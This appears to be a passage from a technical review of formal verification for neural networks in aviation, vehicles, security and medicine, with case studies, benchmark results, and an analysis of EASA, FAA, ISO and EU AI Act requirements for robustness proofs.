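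These proofs took about ten days of computing. By 2020 other methods were much faster. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports that, on one network, Reluplex took 366 seconds to prove property 3 and the fastest of four tools took 17. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled every collision-avoidance property, which, given the usual time limit, means it averaged less than two minutes per property.

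Incomplete methods are faster still. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) reports an Airbus test of local robustness on 304,000 boxes of ACAS Xu inputs. For three differently trained networks, linear relaxation, an incomplete method, proved robustness on 70% to 84% of the boxes in 7 to 15 minutes, while complete verification took 4 to 198 hours.

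Engineers also found unintended behaviour in a collision-avoidance network from Boeing when they analysed it with the verifier Marabou (Cofer, 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*). When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as intended. But it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. For a demonstration, Collins Aerospace added software that predicts the aircraft's path under the network's plan and under a backup plan, then chooses between them. The engineers also tested this safeguard with a deliberately defective network.

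### Bearings, structural stress and braking distance

ForMuLA was a joint project of Collins Aerospace and EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. Its test case was a convolutional network for ground maintenance that estimates how much longer an aircraft bearing will last. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) formalised requirements such as stability, which limits how far a small disturbance can move the estimate. They replaced each requirement on the whole input space with local properties around test points, then combined bounding methods with a search for violations in simulation. They left it to later work to determine how much this replacement misses.

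Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, published the networks and example properties so that others could test their own tools on them. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 62 properties, refuting 23. Because these properties are test problems, the refutations don't show that the estimator is unsafe. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for certification, but that the tools still need to scale better.

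Engineers at Airbus tested networks that predict the stress in 81 places on an aircraft's structure from 216 loads. Such a network could replace a slow simulation and let an airline plan maintenance for each aircraft individually. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) required that no predicted stress change by more than 5% when each load changes by up to 5%. In normalised units, a load of 200 could vary from 190 to 210, and a predicted stress of 100 could then vary only from 95 to 105. Predictions between −10 and 10 could change by up to 1.

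Airbus previously checked stability by sampling points at random around each input. The new procedure starts with an attack, uses CROWN on the points that survive, and gives those CROWN can't resolve to an exact solver. The table shows results for 1,000 test points on two networks, each with two hidden layers of 165 neurons.

| Passes through the training data | Refuted by the attack | Proved by CROWN | Proved by the exact solver | Undecided | Total time | Exact solver alone |
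|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 442 | 554 | 4 | 0 | 17 s | 267 s |
| 500 | 448 | 529 | 23 | 0 | 320 s | 1,091 s |

Verification worked very well here, but the networks failed at about 45% of the points, because a point fails if any one of its 81 predictions moves too far. Longer training didn't help, so Ducoffe and colleagues recommend making stability part of the training objective. They also suggest investigating whether the limits could be loosened. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) later reported early results for certified training, which lowered the attack's success rate by 5% to 10% on separate networks for five problematic outputs.

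Airbus's braking-distance network must never predict a shorter distance than the physical model it replaces, which is too large to run on board. Ducoffe's 2022 slides describe two ways to achieve this. The simpler one adds a fixed amount to every prediction and estimates the remaining risk from samples. An ordinary network underestimated the distance in 55% of cases, with a mean squared error of 5.3. With the best training method, the shifted network was guaranteed to underestimate in at most 4 in 10,000 cases, but its mean squared error was 94. The guarantee is statistical and holds only for inputs from the sampled distribution.

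The other method gives a proof. Suppose the true distance never falls as speed rises, and the network has the same property. If its prediction at speed a is at least the physical model's value at a higher speed b, then for every speed x between them

model(x) ≤ model(b) ≤ network(a) ≤ network(x).

The network therefore overestimates throughout the interval, and engineers can repeat the argument for every interval. But the prediction at a must be high enough for b, so wide intervals force large overestimates. In Airbus's test, the typical (root-mean-square) error rose from 3.3 without a guarantee to 445.7 with one. A network that overestimates this much may satisfy the safety property but be useless to a pilot.

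This argument holds only if the network is monotonic, meaning its prediction never moves the wrong way when an input such as speed rises. An exact solver checked monotonicity for a braking-distance network in under ten hours on a laptop. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, compute lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails, not just whether it fails. Their method also handles discrete inputs, for which gradients don't help. They expect that future regulations may require formal verification of monotonicity.

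### When the module steers a system over time

A module that steers a vehicle affects its own next input, so small errors in a bound can build up. Suppose a vehicle is x metres off its line, and the module orders a correction of 0.5x with an error e of at most 0.1 metres. The next offset is

x − (0.5x + e) = 0.5x − e.

A vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the line is within 0.6 metres after one step and about 0.2 metres after ten. If a program computes the range of the correction separately, as −0.6 to 0.6, it ignores that the correction depends on the vehicle's offset from the line. Its bound on the offset is then 1.6 metres after one step and 69 metres after ten, so it can't prove that the vehicle is safe, even though it is.

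α,β-CROWN can avoid much of this loss by bounding the module and the vehicle's motion as one function. Li and colleagues also describe a way to avoid following the system step by step. An engineer chooses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and proves that V falls at every step. In the example, V can be the size of the offset. After one step it is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, which is less than |x| whenever |x| is above 0.2. Proving this for a single step shows that the offset shrinks towards 0.2 metres or less, however long the vehicle runs. The condition V(x) − V(next x) > 0 has the same form as a positive worst-case margin, so a verifier for certificates can check it.

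The result also depends on the assumptions about how the vehicle moves. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) followed every possible encounter under networks inspired by ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. They proved the system safe for aircraft whose movements stay within set limits. When they relaxed those limits with the same networks, some encounters became potentially unsafe.

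The ARCH competition compares tools for verifying such control loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 benchmarks. The 2026 competition for verifying networks on their own attracted 13 tools, which suggests that engineers have fewer options for verifying a control loop.

### Cameras for taxiing, landing and emergency braking

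To verify a control loop with a camera, a program needs to know which images the camera could produce in each situation. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a neural network that generates images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) applies this approach to an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. Another network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle once per second. The aircraft must stay on the runway and move towards its centre. The image generator has two extra inputs for variation between images, and each further time step in the calculation adds two more.

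The taxiing benchmark uses images of only 8 × 16 pixels. A landing study, *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), uses 16 × 16 pixels and a controller with two layers of 128 neurons. A full-HD camera image has about 2 million pixels. Durand and colleagues certified only a small share of larger runway images.

The best documented recent vehicle trial tested a simulated emergency-braking system. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) examined whether a car stops before reaching an obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a generated 32 × 32 image, and another sets the brakes 20 times per second. They divided all distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. A proof for a cell covers every starting point in it and every image the generator can produce at each step.

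| Images and method | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, earlier method by Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

More than half of the greyscale proofs combined forward and backward calculations. The program calculates which states the car could reach partway through the journey, then works backward from a collision to find which states could lead to one. If the two sets don't overlap, the cell is safe. This method proved 3,774 cells safe, including all 2,669 that the earlier method had proved. Of the 3,867 newly proved cells, 2,208 needed only the forward calculation. Nearly all the undecided colour cells had not yet been analysed, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring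 the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

The refuted cells are weak evidence about the controller's quality, because most of the failures would happen even with perfect braking. Under full braking, the simulated car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. A collision is physically unavoidable in about 32% of the grid, and the greyscale system failed in 35% of cells.

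The colour result also required a simpler network for estimating distance, because the original uses attention, which is harder to bound. In about ten GPU-hours, the program proved 120 cells with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network's average distance error was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the convolutional network. As with certified training, choosing the network that is easier to verify means giving up accuracy.

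All these proofs apply to generated images. The colour generator scored 0.82 for similarity to new images from a driving simulator, on a scale where 1 means identical. Its images have not been compared with those from a real camera, and no theorem limits how much the two could differ. The trial shows that verifying such a loop is feasible, but its proofs don't extend to a car with a real camera.

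### Rail and medicine

Rail and medicine seem to be at an earlier stage. Researchers have studied classifiers for railway signs, but no well-known trial on a train component has results as detailed as Airbus's. In medicine, *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (2023) analyses networks trained on healthcare datasets, not a medical device. It extends an earlier tool to networks with about 80 times as many parameters and checks properties such as tolerance to noise.

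Certification could work well for medical modules whose inputs are a few laboratory values, since the known measurement error of each test gives a natural range for the proof to cover. A single radius for all inputs would make less sense, because a change of 1 means something different for a patient's age than for a blood value.

### Malware, intrusion and spam

Attackers certainly exist in computer security, so worst-case proofs are easier to justify there. But a ball rarely describes what an attacker can do. Someone who disguises malware can add harmless code to a program, but can't remove the parts that do the damage.

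Suppose a classifier flags a program when this score is positive:

2a + 1.5b − c − 0.8d.

The features a, b, c and d each have the value 1 if the program contains them and 0 if it doesn't. The malware needs the suspicious features a and b to work, but its author can add the harmless features c and d. These additions can lower the score from 3.5 to no less than 1.7, so the classifier is robust. A maximum-norm ball of radius 0.1 gives a lower limit of 2.97, but it covers only fractional changes to features, which are impossible, and excludes the real attack. A ball of radius 1 includes the real attack but also allows a and b to be removed, so the lower limit falls to −1.8 and the proof fails.

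Engineers could use a monotonic classifier, whose malware score never falls when an attacker adds features to a program. Attackers could not hide malware by adding any number of features, so the guarantee would not need a radius. However, the classifier could not use harmless features as evidence that a program is safe, so it might raise more false alarms.

The inputs to an intrusion detector depend on each other. If a connection sends 10 packets with 5,000 bytes in total, the average packet has 500 bytes. A ball that lets all three numbers vary independently contains traffic that can't exist. For spam filters, the allowed changes are separate rewordings instead of a continuous range. If 20 words in an email each have one synonym, the email has 2²⁰, or about a million, versions.

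Verifiers can handle security classifiers of moderate size. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN proved most of the properties posed for malware classifiers and refuted the rest. Such proofs would stop a malware author only if the properties describe changes that keep the program working. They also don't cover tampering with the training data. *VPN*, by Sun, Usman and colleagues, addresses that threat with a separate verification method.

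### Approved products

None of these trials involved an approved product that relied on a certificate. The Airbus stress networks were research prototypes, ForMuLA was a demonstration, and ACAS Xu was still being developed mainly around the lookup table when Katz and colleagues tested its networks. No such product is publicly known, though a manufacturer could have given a regulator a certificate without publishing it.

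Cofer, of Collins Aerospace, expected in 2023 that simple networks could be the first to qualify for critical roles. Cofer calls a network simple if its inputs are a few sensor values with known minimums and maximums, which excludes images. With so few inputs, engineers can check the whole operating region instead of a sample. Clavière, also at Collins, describes a method that repeatedly divides such a region into smaller parts to obtain a guaranteed limit on the network's error on new inputs.

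Engineers could do without many of the networks that are easiest to verify, because these networks approximate something that already exists. The ACAS Xu networks approximate a lookup table, and the stress and braking networks approximate physical models. They save memory or computing time, and every answer can be checked against the original. Camera networks have no original to check against. Engineers use them because nobody can specify what a runway or a pedestrian looks like in pixels, which also makes it impossible to fully specify the property to prove.

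## What regulators and standards ask for

Regulators and standards bodies want evidence that a learned module is robust, but they generally don't require a formal proof. EASA, the European aviation regulator, comes closest to requiring one. It expects that engineers will need special verification methods, such as formal methods, to show that a network keeps its properties when they convert it to run on an aircraft.

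### Assurance levels in aviation

In aviation, the amount of evidence required depends on how much harm a failure could do. Engineers assign each function a design assurance level, and level A is the strictest. The table lists these levels with the usual failure-rate targets for large aircraft and the failure-free test hours needed to show each rate with 95% confidence.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Failure-free test hours | Does EASA accept learned modules yet? |
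|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | No |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | No |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | Yes |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | Yes |

The test hours are only a rough guide, because the targets apply to failures of a whole system and engineers don't normally assign a failure rate to software. At level D, one unit could complete the test hours in about four months. At levels A and B, testing can't supply the evidence and a proof would add most, but EASA excludes these levels for now. It cites little operating experience and the lack of an agreed way to meet some of the hardest objectives.

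### EASA's objectives for stability and robustness

The most detailed requirements are in EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2, published in March 2024. It is not binding, but EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Many of the objectives, including the five below, come with an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes evidence EASA would probably accept.

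| Objective | What the applicant should show | Role of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| LM-12 | The trained network is stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise | Not mentioned |
| LM-13 | The trained network is robust in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog, and against adversarial test cases | "Promising", but limited to local evaluations so far |
| IMP-06 | Converting and optimising the network has not harmed its properties | An example of the methods that EASA expects to be necessary |
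| IMP-09 | The converted network is stable under expected disturbances | Not mentioned |
| IMP-10 | The converted network is robust in adverse conditions | Not mentioned |

In EASA's terms, a certificate for a ball of sensor noise is mainly evidence of stability. Robustness covers harsher conditions, most of which lie outside any useful ball. An applicant who relies on such a certificate alone for LM-13 has therefore not dealt with snow or fog. EASA also suggests using formal methods more modestly under LM-13, to search for adversarial inputs and add them to the training data.

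EASA wants the size of the disturbances to be representative of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the module is meant to work. Applicants can therefore use a radius from a research benchmark, such as 8/255, only if the real disturbances are about that large.

LM-12 also covers the whole domain, whereas a certificate covers one ball. Suppose a network has five inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, and each certificate has a maximum-norm radius of 0.05. Ten balls cover the range of one input, so 100,000 (10⁵) cover the domain. Airbus bounded three times as many boxes for the ACAS Xu networks within minutes. An image with 3,072 values would need 10³⁰⁷² balls, so an applicant can only certify a sample. Even with five inputs, a correct network cannot be certified on a ball that crosses the boundary between two answers, so the applicant has to justify those balls separately.

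For IMP-06, a dual bound can carry over from the trained network to the converted one. Suppose no score differs between the two networks by more than δ anywhere in the ball. Each margin then changes by at most 2δ, so the converted network is robust if

J − 2δ > 0.

With J = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a margin of at least 0.03 remains. EASA asks applicants to set a tolerance for such differences. Comparing the networks on test images cannot establish the bound δ, because it has to hold at every point in the ball. Verifying the converted network directly removes the need for δ.

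### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which a second proposal will apply to individual areas of aviation. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to respond to them. Under the terms of reference (EASA, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*), the rules are to build on Issue 2, so its objectives are a reasonable guide for a company planning its evidence now.

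EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. The case for a proof is stronger when there is no pilot to catch errors. But in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) listed robustness testing and performance monitoring among the evidence for AI assurance and did not mention formal proof.

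### The FAA's case-by-case route

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no equivalent list of objectives. It agrees with the applicant on the evidence for each project and records the agreement in an Issue Paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe this process for a Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes, a level D function. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA approved this as a means of compliance that applies to several types of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not list formal proof among the evidence, which is unsurprising because a failure would have minor consequences and a pilot makes the decision.

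The FAA has also told industry that it wants applicants to set requirements for certain characteristics of a trained model, including sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input is disturbed. A dual bound gives a guaranteed limit on that change within a ball around the input, so a certificate would help show that a model meets a sensitivity requirement. It would also suit the FAA, which generally prefers evidence about the deployed product to evidence about how engineers developed it.

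Two research reports funded by the FAA address machine learning in more safety-critical systems, though neither is a rule. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), listed in June, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI and assesses run-time assurance, which monitors a system in operation. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety argument for a hypothetical level A system that uses cameras and neural networks to line up an aircraft with the runway's centre line after touchdown.

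Paul and colleagues' argument has three parts, called overarching properties. Intent means the specified behaviour is what the users need, correctness means the product behaves as specified, and innocuity means anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. A robustness certificate mainly supports correctness. It can't establish that engineers specified the right behaviour, or that a correctly estimated position leads to safe steering. Paul and colleagues therefore argue that a model's robustness has to be linked to the hazards of the whole system, because analysing the model in isolation is not sufficient.

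### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Since 2019, European and US standards committees have been working on a common process for developing learned components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. They planned to publish it in June 2026, but the European committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

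In SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft to the FAA, the committees limited the first issue to networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change after deployment. Applicants can't use that issue above level C. The presentation doesn't mention formal verification. It excludes information security from the scope, so applicants concerned mainly with attackers who design adversarial examples will also need other guidance.

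The draft's limits also differ slightly from EASA's. For air traffic control software, the draft covers the second-highest of four assurance levels, which EASA's Issue 2 excludes for now. Following the standard would not be enough for EASA's approval at that level unless EASA changes its position.

### Other sectors

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), on formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, is the standard most directly about proofs. It explains how to choose and apply these methods, which can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, and is meant to complement statistical testing. The standard doesn't require anyone to seek a proof, and a company that follows it may get only inconclusive results.

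The draft of its planned companion, ISO/IEC 24029-3, defines stability as the ability to produce the same output under specified changes to the input. This definition covers only whether the answer changes, so a contract that requires stability in this sense should also require the answer to be correct. Another draft, on testing and verifying AI systems, describes formal methods as a way to demonstrate robustness, especially in safety-critical applications (ISO/IEC, catalogue entry for 42119-3).

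#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also be resilient to attempts to exploit their weaknesses, and providers must take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The article doesn't specify a perturbation radius or a method of proof, and it allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup systems.

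A technical standard will have to fill in the details. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, expects the main standard for accuracy and robustness to be prEN 18229-2, which was still under development in December 2025. Once the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard, providers who follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. If the standard made proofs either compulsory or optional, that would affect practice more than the wording of Article 15 does.

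The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. The EU Council gave final approval to an amending law in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Under the dates that the Council and the European Parliament had both backed, Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

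Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft, cars or trains, but the Act obliges the EU to take the article's requirements into account when it writes the rules for those sectors. EASA made its proposal of November 2025 for this reason.

#### Road vehicles and medical devices

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is guidance on AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. Manufacturers are to derive safety requirements for the AI system from the hazards of the vehicle and assemble evidence into an assurance argument. A robustness certificate can be part of that evidence, but ISO/PAS 8800 does not make one a general requirement for safety. For conventional software, ISO 26262 recommends formal verification at its two highest integrity levels, though less strongly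 than several other methods.

In draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists inputs altered to deceive a model among the security threats manufacturers should consider. The FDA asks mainly for test results, including results for relevant patient groups, and does not ask for a formal proof. A manufacturer could still offer one, for example to show that a blood test's known measurement error can't change a diagnosis.

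### A certificate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A certificate supports one step of that argument. The table shows how this could work for a module that reads traffic signs.

| Part of the argument | Content | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Sensor noise does not make the module misread a sign | The hazard analysis, which explains why a misreading is dangerous |
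| Assumption about the inputs | The noise on every pixel stays within the radius ε | Measurements of the camera, including old and hot ones |
| Proof | The dual bound is positive for every wrong class | The stored multipliers |
| Trust in the proof | The program that accepts the multipliers is sound | Tool qualification or an independent check |
| Monitoring | The noise stays within ε during service | Tests of the camera while the vehicle is running |
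| Everything else | The module reads ordinary signs correctly, including in fog and in other countries | Test drives, data reviews and the rest of the system's safety measures |

The assumption about the inputs can be the weakest part, because a proof may be correct even though nobody has shown that the region it covers is large enough. In the earlier example of a camera with Gaussian noise, a radius of 5 standard deviations left out about one noisy image in 570. A radius of 7.3 standard deviations would leave out fewer than one in a billion, but only if the noise still follows the Gaussian curve that far from its mean. Checking that rate directly would take about 3 billion images, all within that radius, or more than nine years of recording at ten images per second.

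Monitoring can check part of this assumption. Many image sensors have shielded pixels that receive no light, and a simple program can use them to detect when the noise grows, then hand control to a backup. EASA accepts such monitoring and backups as a way to reduce the risk left by gaps in the evidence about learning, but not as a substitute for the safety assessment.

Images without a certificate need separate evidence. If the certified accuracy is 94.2%, the proofs don't establish how noise affects the other 5.8%. The engineer has to estimate how often those images lead to a wrong answer, or reject them with a check during operation. Changing the weights also invalidates every certificate, so each update to the module requires new proofs, even if its test accuracy hasn't changed.

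### Tool qualification

Tool qualification means showing that a development or verification tool is reliable enough for the work it replaces. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output.

Because a verifier can miss an error in the module but can't introduce one, DO-178C normally places it at the lightest of five tool qualification levels. Qualification at that level relies on tests against the tool's stated requirements and doesn't examine its source code. The next stricter level applies if the software is at level A or B and the applicant also uses the tool's results to skip other work. Functional tests could easily miss an error like the average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA, which appeared only with certain layers. For conventional software, DO-333, a supplement on formal methods,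 also requires the applicant to justify that the method is sound.

With a dual bound, the applicant can avoid qualifying a large verifier, because a small separate program can check the multipliers. EASA similarly says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. For cars, ISO 26262 requires no qualification for a tool if other steps are very likely to detect its errors.

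The same reasoning applies to the training software, which EASA requires applicants to qualify only if they rely on it as evidence. A proof about the final weights holds regardless of how engineers obtained them, so certified training needs no qualification for this purpose. If an applicant instead argues that a network is robust because of how it was trained, the training software becomes part of the evidence.

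### Should the rules demand proofs?

Requiring a certificate would be easy to justify for networks with a few physical inputs. Verifiers can often prove or disprove the properties of these networks in minutes, and a regulator can use the dual multipliers to check the result without trusting the supplier. Failed attacks don't give the same assurance, because a better attack may succeed after approval. A requirement would also encourage companies to consider verification when they choose a network, which would cost them much less than discovering at the end that no bound is tight enough.

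Industry prefers rules that leave the method open. The AIA, the US aerospace manufacturers' association, wants regulators to stay focused on "end safety goals". In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker who describes Collins's cruise-altitude component argues for verifying each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it is a neural network or conventional software. This is an argument against making one technique compulsory, but it leaves room for proofs, since a certificate is evidence about behaviour.

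A rule that names a technique or a network size would also soon be out of date. In 2017, a regulator might have set the size limit for verification at 300 neurons, because an ACAS Xu network of that size took days to check. In 2025, tools completed some proofs for a network with 138 million parameters but failed on many properties of transformers 2,000 times smaller, so no fixed size limit would have separated the feasible cases from the others.

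Requiring a fixed radius could do more harm. Suppose a rule required a certified accuracy of 60% at 2/255 on a task like CIFAR10. The best certifiably trained network, with an ordinary accuracy of 79%, would pass, while a normally trained network with 91% would fail. If the camera's noise never comes close to 2/255 and nobody attacks the system, the rule would exclude the safer network. Suppliers would also have a reason to optimise for the official radius and neglect rain, glare and dirt.

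If a rule requires proofs only "where feasible", a supplier could avoid the obligation by choosing a network that is too large to verify, even if a smaller one would do the job.

The objections are convincing against a compulsory method or a universal radius, but they don't justify leaving proofs entirely to the supplier. A better rule would follow EASA in separating objectives from means of compliance. The regulator would require stability under disturbances whose size comes from measurements, and the applicant would have to attempt a proof with a suitable current tool. The applicant would then report how many cases the tool proved, refuted and left undecided, and what other evidence covers the undecided ones. An applicant whose network is too large for any useful proof would have to show why a smaller one is unsuitable, or use the network only in a less critical role.
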